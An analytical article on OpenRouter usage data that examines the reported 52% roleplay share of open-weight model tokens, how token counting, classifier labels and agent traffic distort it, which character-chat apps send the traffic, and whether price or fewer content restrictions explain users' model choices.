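# Roleplay and companion apps in OpenRouter traffic, and what they show about how language models are used

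## How OpenRouter and character-chat apps work

OpenRouter is an online service that passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of language models, and it publishes counts of the traffic. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, reports that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled there in 2025.

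Companies count and bill language model use in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any company can host or alter it. A closed model, such as Claude or Gemini, is available only through its maker's service or licensed hosts. The study uses "roleplay" for requests that a classifier sorted under roleplaying games or creative dialogue. Adult content has its own category, although some also appears in the study's roleplay breakdown. People commonly read the 52% as a sign that users want models with fewer restrictions, or that many use models for companionship. How strongly the figure supports either reading depends on whose traffic passes through OpenRouter and what a token count measures.

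### What OpenRouter does

A developer who wants to try models from five companies would ordinarily open five accounts and adapt the software to each. OpenRouter replaces these with one account, one request format and one access key, a long password that a program attaches to every request. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model the program has specified, returns the reply, and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. Often several companies run the same model, and *Demand for LLMs*, by the economist Fradkin (2025), describes how OpenRouter can then choose among them by price or speed. Developers can also name a substitute in case their preferred model is unavailable. OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the hosting company and the number of tokens in and out for each request, and the 2025 study uses logs of this kind.

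Customers buy credits in advance. Models are priced per million tokens, usually at one rate for input (everything the program sends) and another for output (what the model writes back), and some models are free. OpenRouter adds no markup to the hosting company's price and makes its money from a fee on credit purchases. In December 2025 the fee was 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE put OpenRouter's share of the spending at about 5%.

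OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion that April, according to Fradkin. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion a day, some forty times the April figure, and a community of over 10 million developers and companies. The number of users is less clear. In early September 2026 OpenRouter's home page listed over 10 million "global users" at the top and, further down, 4.2 million users of 250,000 apps, without defining either. Counting accounts would not show how many people use the service, since one account may belong to somebody who chats with a single character and another to a company whose product serves thousands.

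Stripe names Nvidia, Zoom and Lovable, which makes an app-building tool, among the businesses that use OpenRouter. Fradkin found that programming tools and character apps sent a disproportionate share of the requests. Aubakirova and colleagues report that more than half of usage in 2025 came from outside the United States.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has owned OpenRouter since November 2026. The two companies announced the sale on 19 August, and Stripe announced its completion on 10 November, according to Stripe Japan's press release *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). Stripe did not disclose the price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for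 $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026). At the time of the sale, OpenRouter promised to keep its name and product, and to keep providing "open signals" about how people use models.

### How a character chat works

A character-chat app lets a user talk with a fictional character played by a language model. The character starts as a character card, which is text that the user writes or picks from a collection shared by other users. A card for a retired detective might describe his past and manner of speaking, set the scene in a harbour bar, and supply an opening line. Some cards are a paragraph long, and others are several pages.

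The user then types a message, and the app assembles a request. The request starts with the card, usually with standing instructions, such as to stay in character and never to write the user's lines. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the new message. The model produces the character's reply, which the app displays and adds to the stored conversation. For the next message, the app builds the whole request again with the latest exchange included.

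The app has to do this because a language model, used in this way, keeps no record of earlier requests. If the app sent only the newest message, the model would have no information about the detective, the bar or what the user had just asked. The character's apparent memory is text that the app stores and sends back every time. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to accept at once, the app has to drop or summarise the oldest part, and the character seems to forget it.

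SillyTavern is a program that users install on their own computer and open in a web browser. It stores their cards and chats and has many settings for how to assemble each request, but it contains no language model. OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page describes it as a front end "for power users". To connect it, the user creates a key on OpenRouter, pastes it into SillyTavern's settings and chooses a model from a list. The program sends its requests to OpenRouter under the user's own account, and the user pays for the tokens. Changing models takes a few seconds, and SillyTavern's users have used 504 different models through OpenRouter since July 2023.

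Janitor AI is a website and requires less setup. OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* describe it as a platform where people create characters and chat with them for roleplay and storytelling. Newcomers can pick a character and start chatting without an API key because the site provides its own model. Users who prefer another model can connect an outside service, such as OpenRouter, by entering its web address, a key and the model's name in the site's settings. The chosen model then generates the replies, and the user pays for them.

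So the Janitor AI traffic on OpenRouter comes from users who connected another model instead of using the one the site offered, whether for better prose or fewer refusals. They are probably not typical of the site's visitors. All SillyTavern users have to connect a model themselves, because the program doesn't work without one.

### Traffic that OpenRouter cannot see

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, and much character chat does not. SillyTavern can connect to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, in which case the conversation stays on that computer. Conversations with Janitor AI's own model go only to Janitor AI's servers. Users can also buy a key directly from a model maker such as DeepSeek or Anthropic, and requests made with it normally go straight to the maker. However, OpenRouter lets customers attach keys they bought elsewhere and route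 requests through its system, so its traffic includes some requests made with those keys.

OpenRouter's data leaves out far more non-roleplay use than roleplay. Fradkin points out that it doesn't cover people who use models through the makers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and that some popular programming tools, including Cursor, either bypass OpenRouter or do not disclose their use of it. These gaps make roleplay's share of use look larger than it is, while the absence of models run at home and the sites' own models makes it look smaller. OpenRouter's numbers alone are not enough to work out how large either gap is.

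Aubakirova and colleagues nonetheless call the platform "a representative lens" on how people use language models, because of its scale and global reach. Fradkin, using data from the same platform, concluded that its traffic is not representative of demand for other uses. Fradkin's view is more convincing, because a large sample can still be skewed, and OpenRouter appeals most to people who want to switch between models, which most chatbot users never do.

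Some traffic reaches OpenRouter without appearing in its list of apps. To have a page and a place in the rankings, an app must attach its web address to each request, according to OpenRouter's *app attribution* guide. Requests without the address still use tokens and cost money, but OpenRouter doesn't credit them to any app. The public rankings therefore show only an app's minimum traffic, and its actual traffic is sometimes much higher.

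### What a token count measures

Resending the conversation history greatly increases the token totals. Suppose a character card has 1,500 tokens and a conversation runs for 50 exchanges. In each exchange, the user writes 50 tokens (two or three sentences) and the model answers with 250. The distinct text comes to 1,500 + 50 × 300 = 16,500 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words.

OpenRouter's count is much higher because it adds up the input and output of every request. The first request contains the card and one short message, while the last contains the card, the 49 previous exchanges and the new message.

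| Exchange | Tokens sent | Tokens returned | Running count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,550 | 250 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 4,250 | 250 | 31,500 |
| 25 | 8,750 | 250 | 135,000 |
| 50 | 16,250 | 250 | 457,500 |

By the end, the platform has counted 457,500 tokens, about 28 times the number in the distinct text. The user typed 2,500 of them, or about 0.5%. The character card accounts for 75,000 because the app sent it fifty times.

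For a card of *C* tokens and *n* exchanges of *e* tokens each, the distinct text is *C* + *ne* tokens, while the count is *nC* + *en*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. Doubling the example to 100 exchanges raises the count to 1,665,000 tokens, more than three and a half times as many. The app would not have to trim the history in the original 50-exchange example, because the median model in Fradkin's data could accept about 130,000 tokens at once, eight times the longest request.

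Token counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of users. Someone who tries the detective for a single exchange adds 1,800 tokens, so it would take about 254 such visitors to match the one user who stayed for fifty exchanges. A category can lead the token rankings because it has many users or because it has fewer users who talk for a long time, and the total can be the same either way.

Fifty exchanges is probably longer than usual. Requests in the example average 8,900 input tokens, while Aubakirova and colleagues put the average across OpenRouter at a little over 6,000. Programming requests average well above that, so other kinds average less. With the same card and messages, a conversation whose requests averaged 6,000 input tokens would end after about thirty exchanges and still produce about 18 counted tokens for each distinct one.

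Token counts also don't correspond closely to spending. At the $3 per million input tokens that Fradkin gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the input for the fifty-exchange conversation would cost about $1.34. At the median input price in the same data, 50 cents per million, it would cost 22 cents, and on a free model it would cost nothing. Output tokens typically cost four to eight times as much as input tokens, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of programs that let models use external tools. The character's replies make up under 3% of the tokens in the example, but at those ratios they would account for between 10% and 18% of the bill.

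Resending inflates token counts for programming as well as roleplay. A coding agent, a program that uses a model to read, write and test software over many steps, sends its accumulated context back to the model at each step, and that context may include whole files of code and the output of earlier tests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that single programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, more than all the distinct text in the fifty-exchange chat. Across the whole platform, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 13 to 1 in Fradkin's data. Resending therefore gives roleplay no obvious advantage over programming in a ranking by tokens, but it gives both an advantage over tasks that end after one exchange, such as translating a paragraph or answering a factual question.

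## What the 2025 study found, and how agents changed the totals

The 52% figure rests on much less data than the "100 trillion tokens" in the study's subtitle. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of billions of requests over about two years, but those records contain no text, so they can't show what a request was about. To identify subject matter, the study relies on labels that OpenRouter gave to a small sample of requests, and consistent labels exist only from May 2025. The roleplay figure therefore covers about seven months, up to the end of November.

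### How OpenRouter labelled the requests

OpenRouter samples about 0.25% of prompts and sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google text classifier. The classifier returns one or more subject labels, such as "Roleplaying Games" or "Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study drops labels that score below 0.5 and groups the rest into broad categories. Requests that fit none of these go into "Others", which most of the charts leave out.

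A quarter of one percent of a billion requests is 2.5 million, enough to make random error tiny. A bigger concern is which customers are in the sample. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. People who pay for long chats themselves have good reason to accept, while a company that handles its clients' documents may have to refuse, which would raise roleplay's share. But people who write sexual fiction may be embarrassed and prefer to pay full price to keep it private, which would lower that share. The study doesn't compare customers who share their prompts with those who don't, so the net effect is unknown.

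The 1,000-character limit probably has the largest effect on what "roleplay" means here. That is about 170 words, or 230 tokens, which would cover around 15% of the retired detective's card in the earlier example. Because the card and standing instructions come before the conversation, the classifier would usually receive part of them and none of the chat. If the user leaves the harbour bar scene after ten messages and asks the detective for help with a job application, the later requests, which are also the longest, still count as roleplay. The limit affects other categories too, because a coding agent's requests tend to open with instructions about software tools, whatever the agent is working on.

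The percentages leave out tokens labelled "Others" and those below the confidence threshold, so they are shares of a reduced total. If these exclusions removed a fifth of open-weight tokens, for example, the remaining roleplay would be about 42% of all open-weight tokens instead of 52%. Some of the excluded tokens might also be roleplay, which the classifier may often be unsure about. Code is easy to recognise, but the opening of a character card about a retired detective could resemble crime fiction or a curriculum vitae. The study doesn't give the size of either excluded group or explain how it divides a request's tokens among several labels.

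The study's two published versions also differ on adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues list it as a separate category on the web but count it as roleplay in the PDF. Both versions label 15.4% of roleplay tokens as adult, which fits the PDF's definition better.

### What the labels showed

Roleplay was the largest use of open-weight models in the study, followed by programming, but roleplay's share varied greatly between groups of models. The table also includes two Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and Anthropic's closed model, Claude.

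| Models | Roleplay | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| All open-weight models | about 52% | roughly 15–20% |
| Chinese open-weight models | about 33% | 39%, including technology |
| DeepSeek | often over two thirds, including casual chat and entertainment | a small fraction |
| Qwen | varied from week to week | 40–60% |
| Claude | a sliver | over 80%, including technology |

Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models each handled about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens on average over the year. If roleplay took up a third of the Chinese models' tokens and 52% of the combined total, it must have taken up around 70% of the non-Chinese models' tokens. This difference is a good reason not to treat the 52% average as typical of open-weight models in general.

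The two-thirds figure for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the 33% for Chinese models. By the study's totals, DeepSeek processed 14.37 trillion of the 23.32 trillion tokens that the five largest Chinese developers handled, or 62%. Two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens would be 41% of the Chinese total, which is already more than 33%. Some of the difference is because the DeepSeek figure includes casual chat and entertainment. Timing may explain more of it, because the token totals go back to November 2024, when DeepSeek dominated, but the 33% seems to describe late 2025, after Qwen and others had taken much of its share.

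Within roleplay, nearly 60% of tokens fell under roleplaying games, 15.6% under writers' resources and 15.4% under adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that people use models "less as casual chatbots and more as structured roleplaying or character engines". The labels are weak evidence for that, because a character card reads much like a character sheet in a tabletop game and could get the "Roleplaying Games" label whether the user goes on to play a game or talk about their day. The adult figure is probably too low for the same reason, since a chat can turn sexual long after an innocuous opening.

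### Roleplay as a share of all tokens

The 52% roleplay share covers only open-weight models, though people sometimes repeat it as if it described everything on OpenRouter. Closed models handled about two thirds of the tokens in late 2025, and far less of their use was roleplay. The study doesn't give a combined roleplay share, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate.

Open-weight models had about one third of all tokens, and 52% of that third was roleplay, which makes 17% of the total. To this one has to add roleplay on closed models. Aubakirova and colleagues write that in recent weeks closed models had handled 42% of roleplay tokens and non-Chinese open-weight models 43%, which leaves 15% for Chinese ones. Open-weight models therefore had 58% of all roleplay, and the estimate is

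(1/3 × 52%) ÷ 58% ≈ 30%.

The 58% comes from the text beside a chart and conflicts with the chart's caption. The caption describes roleplay traffic as split between Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models, "roughly evenly divided" by late 2025, and doesn't mention closed models. The text is more likely to be right because it gives a figure for each coloured area of the chart, including the grey one for closed models. An even split also doesn't fit the averages above, which imply that Chinese models handled less than half as much roleplay as non-Chinese open-weight models.

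The estimate combines figures from different periods. The one-third share is from late 2025 and the 58% is from the last few weeks of the data, while the 52% seems to hold for most of the time since May. Replacing the one-third with the open-weight models' average share over the whole year, about 27%, lowers the estimate to 24%. In May, closed models still handled about 70% of roleplay, and using that split with the 27% gives 46%. So roleplay's share of all tokens may have been falling during 2025. That would fit programming's growth from about 11% of tokens early in the year to more than 50% in the final weeks.

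Two other results in the study help to test the 30% estimate. A chart of usage against cost puts roleplay's volume close behind programming's. This is consistent with 30% but doesn't narrow the estimate much, because the chart's scale is logarithmic and 30% and 50% would appear close together. The second result is the mix of uses on closed models. If roleplay was 30% of all tokens and closed models handled 42% of it, then roleplay was about 19% of closed-model traffic. That looks high, since more than 80% of Claude's tokens went to programming and technology, and other closed models, such as Google's, would have had to handle a good deal of roleplay. The true share may well have been nearer a quarter. At either figure, roleplay was a very large use of OpenRouter in late 2025, though well short of half.

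### How people received the finding

Aubakirova and colleagues call the amount of roleplay "surprising" and contrast it with the assumption that people use language models mostly for code, emails and summaries. They describe roleplay's near-parity with programming as "a striking insight" and recommend roleplay as an opportunity for makers of consumer apps. Both companies behind the study had a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenRouter sells the traffic and a16z invests in AI companies.

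Some readers who discussed the study online thought the platform itself explained much of the result. One pointed out that programmers who rely heavily on AI usually subscribe to a tool such as Claude Code or Codex because it costs less than paying by the token, so they never appear on OpenRouter. Another argued that people choose OpenRouter for roleplay partly because it seems more private. The subscription argument is stronger because it gives a financial reason for the absence of a large group of heavy users, while the privacy argument depends on motives that nobody had measured.

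### Agents in 2026

Within a few months, the make-up of OpenRouter's traffic had changed. Much of the growth came from software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task without waiting for a person between steps. In OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from October, Peter Walker explains that the company estimates their share by classing every access key each month as human, mixed or agentic. It looks at how often the key's requests call outside tools, how many turns each conversation has and how quickly one request follows another. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, OpenRouter weights seven such signals and combines them into a score.

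On 6 February 2026, agentic keys used more tokens than human keys for the first time. By the last week of September, they used about seven times as many. In October they accounted for 76% of all tokens on the platform, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

The total also grew enormously over the same period. The table combines that article's monthly figures with the rate Aubakirova and colleagues gave when they released the study, an estimate by OpenRouter's chief operating officer in SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, and a weekly total from EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026).

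| Period | Reported total | Approximate tokens per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early December 2025 | over 1 trillion a day | over 1 trillion |
| January 2026 | about 32 trillion in the month | 1 trillion |
| June 2026 | 28 trillion a week | 4 trillion |
| Early September 2026 | 137 trillion a week | 20 trillion |
| October 2026 | 790 trillion in the month | 25 trillion |

The classes are based on how a key behaves, not on subject matter. Someone who chats through SillyTavern pauses to read and type, so their traffic should fall in the human class. But a company that runs a character-chat product may send thousands of customers' messages through a single key, and requests that arrive a fraction of a second apart could look like an agent's. Some roleplay may therefore be in the mixed or agentic class, and plenty of human traffic is unrelated to roleplay.

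Human use grew as well. 凤凰网 reports that between 6 February and 10 August, tokens from human keys rose from about 0.5 trillion to 1.4 trillion, while those from agentic keys rose from the same level to 7.3 trillion. The article doesn't specify the period these amounts cover, but they only make sense as daily figures, because the whole platform was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day in August. In October, human and mixed keys together used about 190 trillion tokens, around six times OpenRouter's total for January.

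Roleplay's share could therefore have fallen sharply without any decline in roleplay. If roleplay made up 30% of January's 32 trillion tokens, or a little under 10 trillion, the same amount would have been 1.2% of October's total. If roleplay had grown as fast as human keys did between February and August, its October share would have been a little over 3%.

Agents' lead also depends heavily on how one counts the text that they resend at every step. The company running the model can cache the processed version of that text and charge much less for reusing it. OpenRouter found that cached text made up just under 90% of agentic tokens in September. For human keys, most tokens were uncached input, and about another 12% were output. In late September there were about 700 agentic tokens for every 100 human ones. Excluding cached text leaves 70 to 90 agentic tokens and at least 62 human ones, which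 reduces agents' lead from sevenfold to less than one and a half times.

Spending figures are a reason for similar caution. Between early January and mid-November, paid token use rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

The mix of models also changed, so the 52% is unlikely to hold for open-weight models today. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese open-weight models alone made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026, up from a small fraction in March. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show that a single DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens in one week in early December, more than five times what all of DeepSeek's open-weight models processed during the thirteen months of the 2025 study. Roleplay would have to have grown enormously to make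 up half of a total that size.

None of these 2026 figures separates roleplay from other uses. In April, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* included a chart comparing models by use case, which can show the most popular model for roleplay but not roleplay's share of the platform's traffic. By December, the rankings had sections on domains and on the top models for each task. Neither the October newsletter nor the text of that month's rankings gives a roleplay share to compare with the 52%. A share estimated from the main model rankings would be uncertain because their token totals exclude requests that a user or app keeps private.

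## Which apps send the traffic, and whether they seek less-restricted models

OpenRouter's app rankings show which character-chat apps send some of the roleplay traffic. They also help test a common explanation for the 52%, that people use open-weight models for roleplay because those models refuse less.

### How OpenRouter credits an app

An app identifies itself by sending its web address in a header, a short labelled line that accompanies the text for the model. Optional headers supply a display name and a category. All copies of SillyTavern share one page in the rankings, although each runs on a different person's computer.

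Willison (2025), in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, describes a small programming tool that sends these headers, which let Willison see the combined use of everyone who had installed it. The tool's usage page showed 520 million tokens for 3 August 2025, of which 480 million went to a single model. Willison guessed that one person was responsible, since a single enthusiast can produce most of a small app's traffic.

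Developers can also hide an app when they first connect it. OpenRouter still counts a hidden app's tokens but leaves it out of the public rankings. A company might hide its app because it sells sexual chat or because it doesn't want competitors to watch it grow.

Developers choose their own categories, so similar apps can appear in different rankings. ISEKAI ZERO, which offers adventures with "your favorite characters", is listed under games and not in the roleplay ranking. On 21 May 2026 it used 26.8 billion tokens, almost as many as Janitor AI's 28.4 billion, according to OpenRouter's *Entertainment Rankings*. Comparisons between apps are approximate because models divide text into tokens differently and the rankings use each model provider's own count, according to OpenRouter's *Data API* guide.

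### The largest roleplay apps

Eighteen apps appeared in OpenRouter's roleplay ranking on 25 May 2026, with 62.6 billion tokens between them. Janitor AI had half.

| App | Tokens (billions) | Share of listed total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Janitor AI | 31.2 | 50% |
| SillyTavern | 8.5 | 14% |
| HammerAI | 5.8 | 9% |
| Sophia's LoreBary | 4.6 | 7% |
| Chub AI | 4.1 | 7% |
| Thirteen others | 8.4 | 13% |

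The ranking doesn't give the period its token counts cover, but two comparisons show that it is a single day. In March 2026, the main ranking in OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* listed the agent program OpenClaw with 671 billion tokens, close to its daily average of 710 billion for the week (4.97 trillion in total). The entertainment ranking of 21 May listed SillyTavern with 7.84 billion tokens, and SillyTavern's own page that month gave 235 billion for the last 30 days, an average of 7.8 billion a day.

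Fradkin's April 2025 table of the largest apps covers one week. Two coding tools, Cline with 315 billion tokens and Roo Code with 232 billion, led by a wide margin. Three character apps ranked lower: shapes inc with 37.6 billion, SillyTavern with 36.9 billion and Chub AI with 17.4 billion. Together, these three had 13% of the top ten apps' tokens. Janitor AI may still have sent traffic despite being absent from the table, because Fradkin compiled it from lists of the top 20 public apps for each model, and some apps don't let OpenRouter publish their usage.

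SillyTavern appears in both years, so its growth is easier to follow. It used about 5.3 billion tokens a day in April 2025, roughly 2% of everything on OpenRouter. In early December 2026 its page showed 424 billion tokens, apparently for 30 days, which would be about 14 billion a day. This is nearly three times the April 2025 figure but only about 0.05% of the platform's October total. Between May and December its daily rank among all apps fell from 20th to 51st, although its traffic rose by 80%.

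Janitor AI's numbers have been harder to interpret since the summer of 2026, when the site began selling access to other companies' models directly. Some users who would have connected OpenRouter may now buy from Janitor AI instead. The site's *janitor+ Router* guide says paying subscribers can use these models without an API key from another service, although the site still recommends its own model for everyday roleplay. The guide doesn't identify the companies that supply the other models.

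Janitor AI used six times as many tokens as HammerAI but made only about a third more requests, according to Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026), which copied OpenRouter's app listings in August. It lists 37 billion tokens from 2.3 million requests for Janitor AI and 6.2 billion from 1.7 million for HammerAI. Codesota calls these monthly figures, but they are close to the daily ones in OpenRouter's rankings. Janitor AI's requests averaged 16,000 tokens and HammerAI's averaged 3,600. SillyTavern's averaged 19,000, twice the average in the fifty-exchange chat with the retired detective, so its users have longer conversations than in that example, longer character cards, or both.

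### Roleplay from outside the listed apps

The apps in the public ranking seem to account for only a small part of what OpenRouter labels as roleplay. OpenRouter also ranks the models that handle the most roleplay, and a copy of its *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* on another site shows the figures for 1 November 2026. The listed models handled about 3.7 trillion roleplay tokens in a week, roughly 2% of the platform's traffic in an average week of October. OpenRouter estimates category totals by scaling up a sample, so they are less exact than the app counts.

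Even so, 3.7 trillion a week is over 500 billion a day, more than eight times what all eighteen apps used on 25 May. Growth since May and the addition of ISEKAI ZERO would explain only a little of the difference. The rest could come from hidden apps, programs that don't send an address, or businesses with a character feature in another product. Some of it may not be character chat. An AI agent's instructions often begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced travel agent, and a classifier could mistake that for roleplay.

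It is risky to draw conclusions about all roleplay from SillyTavern or Janitor AI, because their users chose to connect a model themselves, whereas users of a hidden commercial app may not know which model they are talking to.

### The case for restrictions

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models have an advantage in roleplay partly because they are "often less constrained by content filters". This is plausible. A company that offers a closed model can block a request before the model receives it, train the model to decline, or close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. Another company can host an open-weight model without the filter or retrain it to refuse less. Someone writing a violent war story or a sexual scene can then switch to another model if the first one declines.

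The study labels about 15% of roleplay tokens as adult, which is probably too low. It also shows a large move towards open-weight models over about six months.

| Models handling roleplay | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Non-Chinese open-weight | 22% | 43% |
| Chinese open-weight | 8% | 15% |

Open-weight models' share was growing in other uses too, but it reached only about a third of all tokens, compared with 58% of roleplay tokens. So something about roleplay in particular probably favoured open-weight models.

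At least one app in the ranking has drawn a regulator's attention over sexual content. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from material about suicide and self-harm. Chub AI then blocked users in Australia, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Character.AI, another of the four, introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s, eSafety reported that March. Companies that defy an order to comply with Australia's codes can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Janitor AI requires users in Brazil and Australia to verify their identity, according to *Janitor AI Explained*, a guide from the payments company Plisio.

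These measures are about children's access to the apps. They are weak evidence about why adults pick one model over another, because an app can offer sexual content and still attract most of its users with its characters or price.

### Problems with that explanation

The study can't show that restrictions caused the move to open-weight models. Its data don't record refusals, so a user who left a closed model after it refused a scene looks the same as one who left to save money. Aubakirova and colleagues themselves offer another reason for the move, which is that developers had begun training models on dialogue and making them play characters more consistently.

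Heavy use of closed models also fits poorly with the explanation. In May 2025, closed models handled more than two thirds of roleplay, even though open-weight alternatives were available and usually cheaper. Either most users rarely ran into the restrictions, or they put up with them for better writing. Much roleplay contains little that a model would refuse. For example, a detective can question suspects in a bar for fifty exchanges without anyone asking for explicit material.

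SillyTavern is another test because its users can switch models in seconds. Fradkin found in 2025 that they used DeepSeek and Claude most. In early December 2026, the ten models they used most came from five companies.

| Company | Models in SillyTavern's top ten | Tokens in 30 days (billions) | Share of top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 84.0 | 34% |
| Google | 2 | 60.4 | 25% |
| Z.ai | 3 | 72.7 | 30% |
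| Xiaomi | 1 | 15.4 | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 12.8 | 5% |

Closed models from Google and Anthropic accounted for 30% of these tokens. OpenRouter's rankings of all its traffic over a 30-day period ending in November show no Google models among the ten most used, and the two from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 13% of the ten models' tokens. By this measure, SillyTavern's users relied more on the big American companies' closed models than OpenRouter's customers did overall. Coding agents that run on cheap Chinese models explain part of the difference, but the comparison is still hard to reconcile with the idea that SillyTavern's users choose models mainly to avoid restrictions.

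But the top ten models account for only 58% of SillyTavern's tokens. The rest are spread over hundreds of other models, and people who want fewer refusals may well prefer specialised versions outside the top ten. OpenAI's absence from the top ten could also reflect stricter rules, but it could equally be about price or style.

### Price and other reasons

Long chats are expensive because the app keeps resending the history, so roleplay users have a strong reason to look for cheap models. Aubakirova and colleagues found a median cost across categories of $0.73 per million tokens, after discounts for cached text, and roleplay cost that much or less. At the average prices customers paid in the study, the fifty-exchange chat with the detective would cost about 18 cents on DeepSeek V3 and 89 cents on Claude Sonnet 4.

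The gap was much wider by November 2026. OpenRouter then listed a leading DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, at 3.5 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. The same chat would cost about 2 cents on the DeepSeek model and $2.03 on Claude. One such chat a day would cost about 65 cents a month on the DeepSeek model and about $61 on Claude, though discounts for cached text would lower the Claude bill.

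That DeepSeek model also ranked first on OpenRouter for finance and academic work. People doing financial analysis don't need a model that will write sexual fiction, so they must choose it for other reasons, most obviously its low price. Price could also explain much of its popularity for roleplay.

A free offer from xAI, the maker of the closed Grok models, gives more direct evidence. For most of 2025, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens that xAI's models handled on OpenRouter. Roleplay's share rose noticeably in late November, at about the time xAI made a model free through some consumer apps. Aubakirova and colleagues think the offer brought in many non-developers. Free access seems to have been enough to attract roleplay to a closed model, though the timing doesn't prove it.

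The investor Tunguz (2025) interprets the study the same way in *The Bifurcation in the AI Market*, with businesses paying for precision in coding while consumers use free models for roleplay. Guides for roleplayers also cover free access closely. *Custom Proxies for Janitor AI* (2025), which explains how to use DeepSeek and other models through OpenRouter, keeps a monthly list of free DeepSeek models that still work. It warns that many requests had been failing since mid-2025 because the company hosting the models gave priority to its own paying customers. In January 2026, the recent highlights of *Sukino's Findings*, an index of roleplay resources, were two free ways to use new models, both through Nvidia's service. These guides' readers evidently care about cost, although such guides attract people looking for a bargain.

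Price can't be the whole explanation either. SillyTavern users sent 12.8 billion tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 in a month, which would cost more than $50,000 at list prices before caching discounts. DeepSeek would have charged a small fraction of that for the same number of tokens, so these users must have valued something about Claude other than its price, most likely how it writes.

OpenRouter attributes users' choices to "consistent personas, natural dialogue, and coherence across long sessions". This is advertising copy, but it fits Fradkin's finding that each app's users spread their requests over several models. A user might want a cheap model for casual banter and an expensive one for a dramatic scene. Model use also differs between apps. Shapes inc, which offers social chatbots, mostly used Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model in 2025, which Fradkin interpreted as a preference for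 cheap, fast models.

The appeal of easy customisation is harder to separate from the appeal of fewer restrictions. A developer may retrain an open-weight model on thousands of pages of fiction to get livelier dialogue, but the same training can make the model more willing to write a violent scene. Users who then move to the new version may like the prose, the permissiveness or both, and token counts can't show which.

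On this evidence, price explains the traffic at least as well as restrictions do, and the cheaper models are often also the less restricted ones. Neither Fradkin nor Aubakirova and colleagues asked users why they chose a model. Fradkin notes that measuring how demand responds to price would require price changes within a single model. Measuring the effect of restrictions would require a similar test, such as tracking a model's traffic after its maker tightened its content rules while its price and writing stayed the same.

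## What conversation studies and surveys say about companion use

Aubakirova and colleagues write that "many users engage with these models for companionship or exploration". Their data can't show this, because the labels distinguish games from code but don't distinguish companionship from storytelling. The claim is also hard to test, because "exploration" could cover almost any game or piece of fiction. Studies that classify whole conversations or ask people how they use the models provide better evidence.

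### Three activities with one label

Three quite different users could start from the same character card, the retired detective in the harbour bar, and so would probably get the same label. One questions him about a murder, or writes a crime novel with him, and would be just as happy with another character next week. Another steers the scene towards sex. A third comes back every evening to tell him about work, and would miss him if the app closed.

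Only the third user is clearly looking for company. The activities also overlap, since a sexual scene may be one evening's fantasy or part of a year-long relationship with a character. A researcher could tell which only by asking the user, or by reading the conversation and probably following the user for some weeks.

Industry sources classify the same app differently. OpenRouter lists Janitor AI under roleplay, while *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, by Moore and Zhao (2025) of a16z, puts it under companionship with Character.AI. Moore and Zhao rank websites by monthly visits and mobile apps by monthly users, and Character.AI has made the website list in all five editions. This is a rough sign that character chat draws a large audience, but visits don't show how long people stay or what they want.

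### Conversations with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts, using OpenAI's records. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations, all from logged-in adults between May 2024 and July 2025. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

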